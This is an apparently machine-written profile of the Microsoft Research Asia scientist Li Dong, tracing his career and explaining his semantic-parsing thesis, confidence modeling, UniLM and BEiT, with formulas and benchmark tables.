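# Li Dong: his career and research from the University of Edinburgh to Microsoft Research Asia

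## Who is Li Dong, and what has his career been?

Li Dong (董力) is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research Asia. He works mainly on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to predict and write more. His best-known papers are UniLM (2019), which trained one model both to understand and to write text, and BEiT (2021), which adapted a method of training language models to images. He earlier earned a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh with a thesis on semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal expressions that a computer can execute. ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group, and its partner society AAAI named the thesis one of two runners-up for their 2019 dissertation award.

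Several researchers share the name Li Dong, so the computer science bibliography dblp numbers them. The Li Dong of UniLM and BEiT is number 0004. The dblp page *Li Dong 0010* lists others at Tsinghua University, Bohai University and Ningbo University, among several more. Number 0010 also has a Microsoft Research affiliation, and could be a colleague or the same man with some of his papers filed separately. A safer way to identify the UniLM and BEiT researcher is by his ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers, which is 0000-0003-3083-7170. The author database csauthors.net gives it in the entry *Li Dong*, next to his three affiliations (Beihang, Edinburgh, Microsoft Research Asia). The same entry lists at least 150 papers from 2011 to 2025, but that count is too high because it includes duplicates such as BEiT, which appears as both a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper. He also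 often writes with Qingxiu Dong, a student he mentored, so "Dong et al." can refer to either of them.

Dong dates the stages of his career like this:

| Dates | Place | Supervisor or mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2010 – Sept 2015 | Beihang University, State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment | Ke Xu |
| May 2012 – Sept 2015 | Microsoft Research Asia, Natural Language Computing group (intern) | Furu Wei |
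| Sept 2015 – July 2019 | University of Edinburgh, Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation (doctorate) | Mirella Lapata |
| June – Aug 2017 | Microsoft Research Redmond, Natural Language Processing group (intern) | Chris Quirk |
| Dec 2018 – present | Microsoft Research Asia | – |

### Beihang and the first years at Microsoft

Dong joined Ke Xu's laboratory while still an undergraduate, and his earliest papers have little to do with language. One is about link prediction, which means using part of a network to guess which other pairs of members are connected. In another, he and his coauthors tried to explain why the number of trips people make inside a city falls off exponentially with distance. Jichang Zhao was first author of the link prediction paper and Xiao Liang of the travel paper, and Dong was third author of both. He began working with text on MoodLens (2012, Zhao first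 author and Dong second), a system that used emoticons to classify the mood of Chinese tweets.

The internship at Microsoft Research Asia began the same year, his final year as an undergraduate, and lasted three years. The fullest account of it is Microsoft Research's *“论文奖项高产户”董力的自我修养* (2021), a profile in Chinese written to mark two awards he had just won. According to the profile, he became interested in language processing because of a system Microsoft demonstrated at a conference in 2012, which recognised speech, translated it and spoke the translation in real time. Deep learning was then just starting to show good results in speech recognition, partly through the work of Microsoft's Li Deng (a different person). Furu Wei, Dong's mentor, noticed the change early and encouraged him to build a deep-learning library from scratch. The two then applied it to question answering, dialogue and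 sentiment analysis (identifying the feeling or opinion a text expresses).

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is in effect one long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To handle text, it first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then takes a vector x and computes something like f(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants and f is a simple function that bends the result so that a stack of layers can represent more than a straight-line relationship. Training starts from roughly random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for each example, often millions of them. A deep-learning library is reusable code for this arithmetic.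 Researchers today download one, but a student who writes one from scratch learns thoroughly how the error calculations work because he has to program them himself.

The profile, published by Dong's employer, gives the laboratory generous credit for his later success. So does Dong, who told the interviewer that the laboratory's foresight let him encounter deep learning so early. The publication record supports at least some of this. In 2015 he was first author, with Wei second, of a paper that used a neural network to answer questions from Freebase, a large public database of facts. Edinburgh's archive record for his doctoral thesis, *Learning natural language interfaces with neural models* (2019), lists that paper among its related publications. He had therefore begun working on getting a computer to answer plain questions from a database before he left for Scotland. Microsoft also gave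 him a fellowship in 2015.

### Edinburgh, and a summer in Redmond

At Edinburgh, his main supervisor was Mirella Lapata and his second was Adam Lopez. His thesis is about natural language interfaces, software that lets people instruct a computer in ordinary English. One difficulty is that a question and the database query that answers it differ in length and in the order of their parts, so a network can't simply swap each word for a symbol.

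Dong's starting point was the encoder-decoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder reads the sentence and turns it into vectors, one for each word. The decoder writes the output one symbol at a time, and each choice depends both on the input and on what it has written so far. In the earliest designs of this kind, everything the decoder knew about the sentence had to pass through a single vector, which is a tight squeeze for a long sentence. Attention gets around this by letting the decoder weigh the parts of the input differently at every step. Suppose h₁, h₂ and so on are the vectors for the input words, and s is the vector for the decoder's present state. A common version compares s with each word by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up, which gives a score h·s, and then turns the scores into weights:

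aᵢ = exp(hᵢ·s) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ·s)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The decoder then uses the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ. If the question asks for the state with the largest area, most of the weight should fall on "largest" when the decoder writes the operator that picks a maximum. In *Learning Natural Language Interfaces with Neural Models* (2021), a short article with the same title as his thesis, Dong describes what the network learns this way as "soft alignments" between the sentence and the formal expression, and nobody has to label which word goes with which symbol.

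Researchers test such a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers and an agreed scoring method, so that they can compare different systems on the same problems. One benchmark Dong used is GEO, which pairs questions about United States geography with their correct formal expressions. A benchmark score is evidence only about questions similar to those in the set, and this limit applies to nearly every result in his career.

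In the summer of 2017 he went to Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond, where Chris Quirk was his mentor. The visit led to one of the main topics of his thesis, how a semantic parser can estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. Dong told Microsoft Research in 2021 that Quirk had suggested the direction with the needs of trustworthy AI systems in mind. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Learning Natural Language Interfaces with Neural Models* (2018), he also thanks Quirk for inspiring that part of the research. The resulting paper came out in 2018 with Dong as first author, Quirk second and Lapata third.

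The sources disagree about when the doctorate ended. According to the 2021 profile, he finished in 2018 and returned to the laboratory that year, and the title page of the thesis is also dated 2018. But he lists his time at Edinburgh as ending in July 2019, seven months into the Microsoft job. The university received the thesis on 18 March 2019 and gives 1 July 2019 as its date of issue. He probably wrote the thesis in 2018, started work in December, and officially remained a student until the university had completed the formalities. The archived copy dates from after the examiners, Mark Steedman and Luke Zettlemoyer, had read the thesis, since it thanks them for detailed comments that improved the text. Either year is defensible for the doctorate, but 2019 is the better choice for a citation.

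### Back at Microsoft

Dong returned as his field was adopting a new kind of neural network. His Edinburgh networks were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. In 2017 researchers at Google had published a different design, the Transformer, which replaces the running summary with attention within the text itself. In each layer, the vector for each word becomes a weighted average of the vectors for other words. The network doesn't have to finish processing one word before starting the next, so the computer can process a whole passage at once. This made it practical to train far larger models on far more text.

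The other change was in where the training examples come from. Training a semantic parser the way Dong had at Edinburgh requires someone to write out the correct formal expression for every sentence, which few people can do. His 2021 article still lists this as an open problem, along with the small size of the training sets. Pre-training avoids much of the trouble. A model first trains on large amounts of ordinary text, for instance by filling in words that the researchers have hidden. The hidden words serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a particular task, for which a modest number of labelled examples may be enough. Google researchers had made the case for this two-step method in October 2018, two months before Dong started, with BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words.

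He moved into the new area right away, and by the time of the 2021 profile his main subject was large pre-trained language models. The profile mentions UniLM and a multilingual relative, InfoXLM, as his team's work. The group he had joined, Natural Language Computing, has since changed its name to General Artificial Intelligence. Its public page, Microsoft Research's *General Artificial Intelligence*, lists its current subjects as large foundation models (pre-trained models that serve as the base for many uses), language, speech, AI agents and systems that combine several kinds of data. The page also lists UniLM and BEiT among the group's notable models.

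Dong is now a Principal Researcher. Microsoft Research's *General Artificial Intelligence* (1998) lists him as one of the group's ten named members. The latest dated confirmation of his membership is a copy of the page's underlying web record made in June 2026; the record itself has a creation date of 1998 and an edit date of August 2025. Furu Wei, who mentored Dong in 2012, now leads the group. Wei is also a vice president of Microsoft Research and the chief scientist of its Asian laboratory, according to Microsoft Research's *Furu Wei*. Outside the company, Dong does a fair amount of peer review. This includes serving as a senior area chair (one of the people who oversee the reviewing of submissions) for the language-processing conference ACL in 2025 and 2026.

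### The people he works with

Dong has published almost everything jointly, often with the same people. Microsoft Research's list of his papers from December 2019 to April 2026 leaves out quite a few, but it is good enough for a rough count. Of the 61 different papers it lists with authors' names, Wei co-wrote 55, Shaohan Huang 29, Wenhui Wang 14 and Zewen Chi 13.

Dong's connection with Wei dates from his first internship. He and Huang first appear as co-authors in 2017, on a paper about generating product reviews, while Dong was at Edinburgh. Dong is the first author and Huang the second, followed by Wei, Lapata, Ming Zhou and Ke Xu, a list that includes his supervisors from Beihang and Edinburgh and his Microsoft mentor. He evidently kept ties to Microsoft throughout his doctorate. Wang first appears as a co-author on papers from 2019, Dong's first full year back at Microsoft, including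 UniLM.

Chi belongs to another group of collaborators, the students Dong mentored at Microsoft Research. Hangbo Bao and Yaru Hao first published with him in 2019, Chi in 2020 and Damai Dai in 2021. Bao was later first author of BEiT, and Hao and Dai were first authors of the main studies of what happens inside language models. On those papers the student's name comes first and Dong's second, with Wei further down. In this field that order usually means that the student did the largest share of the work and the second author guided it from day to day, though conventions vary and author lists are only a rough guide. Hao's 2021 paper, which won the second of the two awards that Microsoft's profile refers to, also has Ke Xu as a co-author, ten years after Dong started out in Xu's laboratory. Bao, Hao and Chi were still publishing with Dong in 2026, after their internships had ended.

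### His advice on research

Asked in the 2021 profile about going from student to researcher, Dong compared a student and a supervisor to the two halves of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second judges them. The student comes up with ideas and the supervisor catches the bad ones early. In a job, he said, no one fills the supervisor's role, and a researcher has to carry an idea the whole way alone. In return, the job offers contact with real uses and the problems that turn up in them. His example was the confidence question that Quirk had given him.

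He gave researchers three pieces of advice. The first was to try to produce a series of landmark works and connect them into a line of research. His own doctoral thesis fits that description, since it combines papers from 2016, 2017 and 2018 into a single argument. The second was not to let short-term goals crowd out long-term ones. Researchers competing ever harder on a narrow problem may find that an outsider has made the contest pointless by taking a different route, so he suggested occasionally looking at one's work from another angle. He was probably drawing on experience, since he had specialized in semantic parsing before switching to pre-trained models two years earlier. The third was to aim a little higher than feels comfortable and not to fear failure, because a researcher whose projects all succeed may be playing safe and missing chances.

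The profile contains no views on AI safety, risk or governance, and the nearest it comes is his remark about Quirk and trustworthy systems.

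## How did his doctoral work turn sentences into commands?

To answer the question "which states border Texas?", a database needs an instruction in an unambiguous notation, roughly "list every x such that x is a state and x borders Texas". A semantic parser translates the question into this instruction, which is called a logical form. For his doctorate, Dong built semantic parsers from neural networks, using as little hand-written knowledge as he could.

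Researchers had been writing parsers by hand since about 1960. Dong's thesis describes one success, LUNAR, which in the early 1970s let geologists ask questions in English about the Apollo 11 samples. It worked out the grammar of each sentence, then applied rules to turn the pieces into a query. Such systems handle only the phrasings their builders anticipated, and a new subject needs new rules. From the 1990s researchers trained statistical parsers on sentences paired with logical forms, but most of these still relied on hand-made templates, word lists or features. Many also worked in stages, so grammatical errors made in an early stage carried through to later ones.

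### The 2016 parser

*Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* (Dong and Lapata, 2016) replaced the stages with a single encoder-decoder that learns directly from the pairs. Robin Jia and Percy Liang also presented a neural parser at the same conference, as did Wang Ling and several colleagues.

An example from the thesis shows how it works. The request is "I need to go from Boston to Dallas", and its logical form, slightly simplified, is:

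`(lambda x (and (from x boston) (to x dallas)))`

This means "every x such that x leaves from Boston and x goes to Dallas". Before the request reaches the network, a simple program replaces names and numbers with placeholders. The request becomes "I need to go from ci0 to ci1", and the logical form changes in the same way. This is necessary because the training sets are small. In one of them, about 92% of the city names occur fewer than four times, too few for a network to learn anything reliable about each city. After parsing, the program puts the real names back.

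Once the encoder has turned the request into vectors, the simpler of the paper's two decoders writes the logical form as a flat sequence, which here means 17 symbols, eight of them brackets. At each step it assigns a probability to every symbol in its vocabulary and writes the most probable one. The probability of the whole logical form is the product of the steps:

p(y₁, y₂, y₃, …) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

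where every factor also depends on the request. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct logical forms as probable as possible.

Attention enters at each of these steps, by the formula in the previous section. If three words score 2, 0 and 0, for example, their weights come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The decoder then mixes the weighted average of the word vectors, c, with its own state s:

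u = tanh(W₁s + W₂c)

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. A final table of weights turns u into the probabilities for the next symbol. When the decoder has just written "to x", a well-trained network should put much of its attention weight on the end of the request, where the destination is.

The flat decoder has an obvious weakness, which is that it has to keep track of the brackets. After "ci1" it must write exactly three closing ones, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will. Dong and Lapata's other decoder writes the logical form as a tree instead. It has a special symbol, the nonterminal (N below), that means "a branch goes here". For the same request it writes four short sequences:

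1. `lambda x N`
2. `and N N`, which fills the N in line 1
3. `from x ci0`, which fills the first N in line 2
4. `to x ci1`, which fills the other

Each branch starts from the vector that the network computed when it wrote the corresponding N. The decoder receives that vector as an extra input at every step inside the branch, so it always has information about where the branch belongs. The program adds one pair of brackets per branch afterwards, so the brackets always match. The output can still be wrong in other ways, for instance by including a "from" with no city.

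### How well it worked

Dong and Lapata tested both decoders on four datasets. Jobs has 640 questions about job listings, 500 for training and 140 for testing. Geo has 880 questions about United States geography, 600 for training and 280 for testing (the thesis corrects the 2016 paper's figures of 680 and 200). ATIS has 5,410 requests to a flight booking system, of which 4,480 are for training and 450 for testing. IFTTT is much larger, with 77,495 training and 4,294 test examples. It pairs small automation programs from a website, such as "text me if the door opens", with descriptions that the site's users wrote. Chris Quirk, later Dong's mentor in Redmond, had built it with two colleagues.

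On Jobs, Geo and ATIS the score is the percentage of test questions for which the parser produced exactly the right logical form:

| | Jobs | Geo | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat decoder | 87.1 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| Flat, without attention | 77.9 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| Flat, without placeholders | 70.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| Tree decoder | 90.0 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Tree, without attention | 83.6 | 76.8 | 77.5 |
| Best earlier system | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.3 |

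The tree decoder leads by only four questions out of 140 on Jobs and seven out of 280 on Geo. The thesis adds significance tests, in which only the Geo result passes the usual 5% threshold. Attention made a much larger difference, between 6 and 12 points. The placeholders, the least sophisticated part of the system, helped the flat decoder even more, by 12 to 16 points. They also depend on some hand-made knowledge, since the program finds the names by matching words against lists.

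The bottom row of the table needs some explanation. Dong and Lapata reported in 2016 that the tree decoder tied for first place on ATIS, but their comparison left out a 2014 parser by Wang and colleagues. Dong included that parser in his thesis, where it beats both decoders on Geo and is almost seven points ahead on ATIS. The Jobs comparison is only approximate because the best score is from a system that researchers marked on its answers, not its logical forms. These results show that one general design, with no changes between datasets, could come close to specialized parsers on two quite different notations. Microsoft Research's 2021 profile goes further than these results justify when it credits Dong's work with settling doubts about whether neural networks could understand language accurately.

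IFTTT descriptions are so loose that a parser almost never reproduces the whole program, so this dataset uses a different measure. F1 combines the share of the parser's pieces that are correct with the share of the correct pieces it found. On the test examples with English descriptions, the flat decoder scored 50.1 and the tree decoder 50.4, against 49.3 for the method that Quirk and his colleagues had published with the data. On a cleaner subset, where at least three people had independently reproduced the program from its description, the decoders led by more, scoring 73.7 and 74.2 against 66.5. Much of the difficulty on the larger set therefore probably came from the descriptions.

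Dong and Lapata also examined the errors. Some came from the placeholder program, which sometimes misread the verb "may" as the month. Others came from rare words, or from ambiguous ones like "6 o'clock", which could be morning or evening. The decoder also skipped words, because this kind of attention doesn't track which words it has already covered. Given "show me the flight to and from" an airport, it produced a query only for flights from there. With the flat decoder, badly formed trees made up 11.27% of the errors on the ATIS development set, the examples researchers use for tuning. The tree decoder removes these errors, but they were a small share of the total, which helps explain why the overall gain was small.

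### Sketch first, details later

The bracket problem is one part of a larger one. A logical form mixes the overall shape of a request with small details, and both decoders had to produce them together. Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Coarse-to-Fine Decoding for Neural Semantic Parsing*, split the job in two. For "all flights from Dallas before 10am", the full logical form is, again simplified:

`(lambda x (and (flight x) (from x dallas) (< (departure_time x) 10am)))`

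One decoder first writes a sketch of it:

`(lambda (and flight@1 from@2 (< departure_time@1 ?)))`

The number after @ is how many arguments are missing, and the question mark stands for a missing value. Another encoder turns the sketch into vectors, and a second decoder fills in the details using both the sketch and the original sentence. It has to follow the sketch wherever the sketch already fixes a symbol. If x is the sentence, a the sketch and y the full logical form, then

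p(y | x) = p(a | x) × p(y | x, a)

Each logical form has exactly one sketch, so the split loses nothing. Sketches are easier to get right because they're shorter, averaging 9.2 symbols on ATIS against 21.1 for the full form. Requests that differ only in their details also share a sketch, so the network has more training examples of each sketch.

The paper keeps Geo and ATIS and adds two datasets. Django pairs 18,805 lines of Python code with English descriptions. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables, each paired with a query in SQL, the standard database language. No table in the WikiSQL test set appears in training, so the network can't rely on memorized tables and is given the column names along with each question. The correct query can depend on those names. For example, "how many presidents are graduated from A" requires counting rows if the table lists presidents, but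 looking up a number if the table has a "number of presidents" column.

| Percentage exactly right | Geo | ATIS | Django | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, no sketch | 85.0 | 85.3 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Sketch, then details | 88.2 | 87.7 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Details only, with the correct sketch supplied | 93.9 | 95.1 | 83.0 | 73.0 |

The two-stage method outscored the one-stage version on all four datasets, and Dong reports in his thesis that every gain was statistically significant. On Django and WikiSQL, it beat the best earlier systems that Dong and Lapata listed, which scored 71.6 and 61.3. On Geo and ATIS, it still scored below the 2014 parser.

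The last row of the table shows the results when the program is given the correct sketch. This removes more than half of the errors on ATIS, so most of them began in the first stage. The program commits to the most probable sketch and never reconsiders it, so a bad sketch ruins whatever follows. On WikiSQL, whose training set contains only 35 different sketches, the one-stage network already got the sketch right 95.4% of the time, and nearly all the improvement came from filling in the details. About 86% of the sketches in the ATIS development set occur in the training data, as do all of those for WikiSQL, so the scores are little guide to how the method handles requests with a new structure.

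The program committee of ACL, the main conference on language processing, gave the paper an honourable mention for best paper, according to ACL 2018's *Best Paper Honourable Mentions* (2018).

### Knowing when the parser is probably wrong

All these parsers share a fault that matters a good deal in practice: they produce a logical form for any input, even when it's little better than a guess. If the command is going to book a flight or unlock a door, it would be useful to know when to stop and ask the user. The usual approach was to take the probability that the network gave its own output as a measure of confidence. Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018), in *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, argued that this is unreliable, partly because neural networks often fit their training data too closely. They measured three kinds of uncertainty instead:

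- **Model uncertainty** comes from the network's own weights. The researchers ran the same sentence through the network 30 times, switching off a random tenth of the values in certain layers each time (a technique known as dropout), and checked how much the probability of the answer moved. They did the same with small random noise.
- **Data uncertainty** arises when a sentence is unlike the training examples. They counted unknown words and used a separate language model to estimate how unusual the sentence was.
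- **Input uncertainty** is ambiguity in the sentence itself. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" has two good readings, and the sign of this is that several candidate answers get similar probabilities.

A separate model, trained on examples that the parser hadn't trained on, combines these measurements into a confidence score between 0 and 1. To test it, they ranked the parser's answers by confidence and by actual quality and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The new score reached 0.625 on IFTTT and 0.793 on Django, compared with 0.477 and 0.694 for the usual method. A system could decline to answer when the score is low and be right more often on the rest, though on IFTTT it would still misjudge many cases.

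Most of this came from model uncertainty. On Django, the noise test alone reached 0.78, so the other measures added very little there. Data uncertainty contributed least, but Dong and colleagues point out that most test sentences resembled the training data. It could well matter more with real users, who are likely to type things the developers never collected.

They also traced the uncertainty back to particular words. Their method starts from an uncertain symbol in the output and works backwards through the network, dividing the uncertainty at each unit among its inputs in proportion to how much each one contributed. The total stays the same throughout, and each word ends up with a share of it. The four words with the largest shares overlapped by about 79% with a reference list on both datasets, compared with 74% and 68% for a method based on attention. However, the researchers had generated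 the reference list by adding noise to one word at a time, not by having people mark the words, so the test compares one automatic estimate with another.

### The thesis and its award

The thesis combines these three papers with a 2017 paper on paraphrase, which Dong wrote with Jonathan Mallinson, Siva Reddy and Lapata. The 2017 paper deals with gaps in small training sets. A parser trained only on "who created Microsoft" may fail on "who started Microsoft", so the system generates several rewordings of a question and learns which ones are most likely to lead to the right answer. In 2021, Dong listed some of the thesis's limitations. Its parsers worked in one subject area at a time, only in English, and without any memory of earlier turns in a conversation.

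Dong was a runner-up in the dissertation award's first year. Leading universities could each nominate one candidate, according to Microsoft Research. ACM SIGAI gave the prize to Jiajun Wu of MIT for *Learning to See the Physical World*, and the other runner-up was Aishwarya Agrawal of Georgia Tech. AAAI lists both runners-up as honorable mentions.

General-purpose language models now do much of this work. A user can give a model a question and the names of the tables and columns, and it will write the query without anyone having trained a parser for that database. Like Dong's decoders, it writes the query one symbol at a time, with attention over the question.

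## How do UniLM and BEiT work, and what was his part in them?

UniLM and BEiT both rely on masked prediction, BERT's method of training a network to fill in hidden parts of its input. UniLM varies which words the network can use to predict the hidden ones, and BEiT applies the method to images instead of text.

### UniLM: one network, several masks

When Dong returned to Microsoft, there were two main ways to pre-train a Transformer on text. OpenAI's GPT predicted each word from the words to its left, which suits writing because a program partway through a sentence has only those words to use. BERT predicted hidden words from the words on both sides. This helps with understanding, since the sense of a word often depends on what follows it, but it makes BERT awkward for writing.

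In *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network to both understand and generate language. Dong is listed first among four equal contributors, ahead of Nan Yang, Wenhui Wang and Furu Wei, followed by five more Microsoft researchers.

Their method makes a small addition to attention. If sᵢⱼ is word i's score for word j, UniLM adds another number, Mᵢⱼ, before turning the scores into weights:

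aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Mᵢₖ)

The table of these numbers is the attention mask. An entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, so word j can contribute to word i's average. An entry of −∞ removes word j from the average by making its weight zero, since exp(−∞) = 0.

In sequence-to-sequence mode, the network reads one text and writes another. With the words "the cat sat down", for example, it might read "the cat" and write "sat down". Each row below is for one word, and its four entries show whether the network can use "the", "cat", "sat" and "down", in that order, when computing that word's vector.

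| | Bidirectional | Left-to-right | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −∞, −∞, −∞ | 0, 0, −∞, −∞ |
| cat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −∞, −∞ | 0, 0, −∞, −∞ |
| sat | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, −∞ | 0, 0, 0, −∞ |
| down | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If all the scores for "sat" are equal, the bidirectional mask gives each of the four words a weight of one quarter. The other two masks give "the", "cat" and "sat" a weight of one third each, and "down" a weight of zero.

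The left-to-right and sequence-to-sequence masks differ here in one entry, which determines whether "the" can use "cat". For a 500-word article they differ in 124,750 entries, which lets the network process the whole article in both directions before it writes a summary. The words of the article still can't use the words of the summary. If they could, "the" could pick up information about "down" in one layer and pass it to "sat" in the next, and the network would have access to the word it was supposed to predict.

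UniLM uses the same weights in every mode. The researchers started from the large version of BERT, with 24 layers and about 340 million weights, and trained it further on the same text BERT had used, English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They hid 15% of the words or word pieces. They used the bidirectional mask a third of the time, the sequence-to-sequence mask another third, and alternated between the left-to-right and right-to-left masks for the rest. Training took about 770,000 steps, or roughly three weeks on eight graphics cards at the speed they report.

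To fine-tune UniLM for a writing task, Dong and his colleagues hid words only in the text it had to write. They sometimes hid the end marker too, so that the model would learn when to stop.

### What UniLM achieved

In 2019, Dong and his coauthors compared UniLM with the best systems they knew of. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure how much a machine's text overlaps with text a person wrote, and F1 here measures the same overlap for answers.

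| Task | Measure | UniLM | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news (CNN/DailyMail) | ROUGE-L | 40.51 | 38.47 |
| Short news summaries (Gigaword) | ROUGE-L | 35.75 | 34.89 |
| Writing a question for a given answer (SQuAD) | BLEU-4 | 22.12 | 18.37 |
| Writing answers in a conversation (CoQA) | F1 | 82.5 | 45.4 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | F1 | 83.4 | 81.8 (BERT) |
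| Finding answers in a conversation (CoQA) | F1 | 84.9 | 82.7 (BERT) |

The first row compares UniLM only with systems that write summaries in their own words. The best system that copied whole sentences from the article scored 39.63, and it scored about the same as UniLM on two other versions of the ROUGE measure.

Pre-training helped most where labelled data was scarce. When trained on only 10,000 of Gigaword's 3.8 million examples, UniLM scored 30.56, compared with 23.48 for MASS, another pre-trained model, and 10.42 for a Transformer with no pre-training. The researchers also used their question-generation model to produce millions of questions and trained their question-answering model on them, which raised its SQuAD 2.0 score from 83.4 to 87.6.

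On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, UniLM scored about the same as BERT. For instance, it scored 87.0% to BERT's 86.7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training UniLM to write as well had not made it worse at understanding, so people could use one model for both tasks instead of running two.

It's harder to say whether learning several modes together made UniLM better. It started from BERT's weights and then trained for much longer, so the extra training could account for some of its lead over BERT. Training the same network for the same time in only one mode would settle this, but Dong and colleagues left such comparisons for future work.

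The automatic measures also have limits. In a test of conversational replies, UniLM scored 2.669 on one measure and the human replies scored 2.650, which hardly shows that it converses better than people. The researchers picked the paper's sample texts by hand as the best of ten. One is a fluent biography of the composer Maurice Ravel with made-up works and dates.

A follow-up, *UniLMv2* (2020), has Hangbo Bao as first author and Dong as second. It saves computation by training the bidirectional and sequence-to-sequence modes in a single pass through the network. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), a survey, lists BERT and GPT-2 among the models that UniLMv2 reportedly outperformed by a significant margin.

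### BEiT: hiding pieces of a picture

*BEiT* (Bao, Dong et al., 2021) was an attempt to do for images what BERT had done for text. Bao, then Dong's intern, is the first author and Dong the second, followed by Songhao Piao of the Harbin Institute of Technology and then Furu Wei.

A hidden word is one of perhaps 30,000 in a vocabulary, so a network can give each candidate a probability. Images have no such vocabulary. The obvious alternative is to predict the colour of every hidden pixel, but the researchers argued that this wastes the network's capacity on fine texture and on details it can copy from just next to the gap. They used visual tokens instead. One photograph of 224 by 224 pixels goes through the following steps:

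1. The program cuts the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch is 16 pixels square and so consists of 768 numbers, three for each pixel.
2. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns the complete photograph into 196 visual tokens, one for each patch. Each token is a code number from a vocabulary of 8,192.
3. The program hides up to 75 of the patches, about 40%. It picks rectangular blocks of at least 16 patches, because a single missing patch is too easy to guess from its neighbours.
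4. The Transformer receives the visible patches, with the same placeholder vector in every gap, and predicts the visual token for each hidden patch.

The tokenizer came from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI had trained the tokenizer together with a second network whose job was to redraw the image from the tokens alone, so each token has to carry some information about what its part of the image looks like.

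If H is the set of hidden patches, x̃ the photograph with those patches hidden, and zᵢ the correct token for patch i, then training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible over all the photographs:

Σ log p(zᵢ | x̃), for every i in H

For each hidden patch, a network scores log(1/8192), about −9.0, if it spreads its probability evenly over all 8,192 tokens, and 0 if it puts all of it on the right one. The bidirectional part of UniLM trains the same way, but it predicts words instead of visual tokens.

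Bao and his coauthors trained BEiT on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, without using the labels. Training went through the set 800 times and took about five days on 16 graphics cards. They then dropped the tokenizer, added a small output layer and fine-tuned the network with labels.

### BEiT's results, and tokens against pixels

In the ImageNet test, a model must assign a photograph to the correct one of 1,000 categories. DINO and MoCo v3, BEiT's main rivals among methods that train without labels, taught a network to produce matching vectors for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same photograph. The base models have 86 million weights and the large ones 307 million.

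| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Image width in pixels | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training (DeiT) | 224 | 81.8 | – |
| DINO | 224 | 82.8 | – |
| MoCo v3 | 224 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| BEiT | 224 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| Pre-training on 14 million labelled images | 384 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| BEiT | 384 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

BEiT ties with MoCo v3 at base size but beats it at large size. At the higher resolution, the large model also beats pre-training on a much larger labelled dataset.

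The other main test was ADE20K, in which a program labels every pixel of a scene with one of 150 categories. The score, mIoU, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, averaged over the categories. BEiT scored 45.6, compared with 45.3 for supervised pre-training on ImageNet and 44.1 for DINO. Fine-tuning BEiT on ImageNet's labels before training it on ADE20K raised its score to 47.7.

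To find out whether the tokens mattered, the researchers trained shorter versions of BEiT, with 300 passes through the data, and changed one part at a time:

| What the network predicts | How patches are hidden | ImageNet | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | In blocks | 82.86 | 44.65 |
| Tokens | Singly, at random | 82.77 | 42.93 |
| Pixels | In blocks | 81.04 | 41.38 |
| Pixels | Singly, at random | 80.50 | 37.09 |

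Predicting pixels instead of tokens lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points, leaving the network less accurate than one with no pre-training. This result made the tokens seem essential.

BEiT did poorly on linear probing, which tests how much pre-training achieves on its own. In this test, researchers freeze the network and train only a simple classifier on its output. BEiT's base model scored 56.7%, far behind DINO's 78.2%, so it needed fine-tuning to be competitive.

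### The challenge from masked autoencoders

Five months after BEiT, a team at Facebook AI Research did slightly better by predicting pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches at random and gave the main network only the 49 that remained. A second, much smaller network took the main network's output and reconstructed the missing pixels. They discarded the smaller network after pre-training.

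Their method, MAE, beat BEiT on ImageNet by 0.4 points at base size and 0.7 at large size. It also ran about 3.5 times faster per pass through the data because the main network skips three quarters of every image.

They also tested tokens within their own design, comparing the DALL-E tokenizer that BEiT used with pixels normalized by each patch's average and spread. At base size, both scored 83.6. At large size, tokens scored 85.7 and pixels 85.9, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Raw pixels scored slightly lower.

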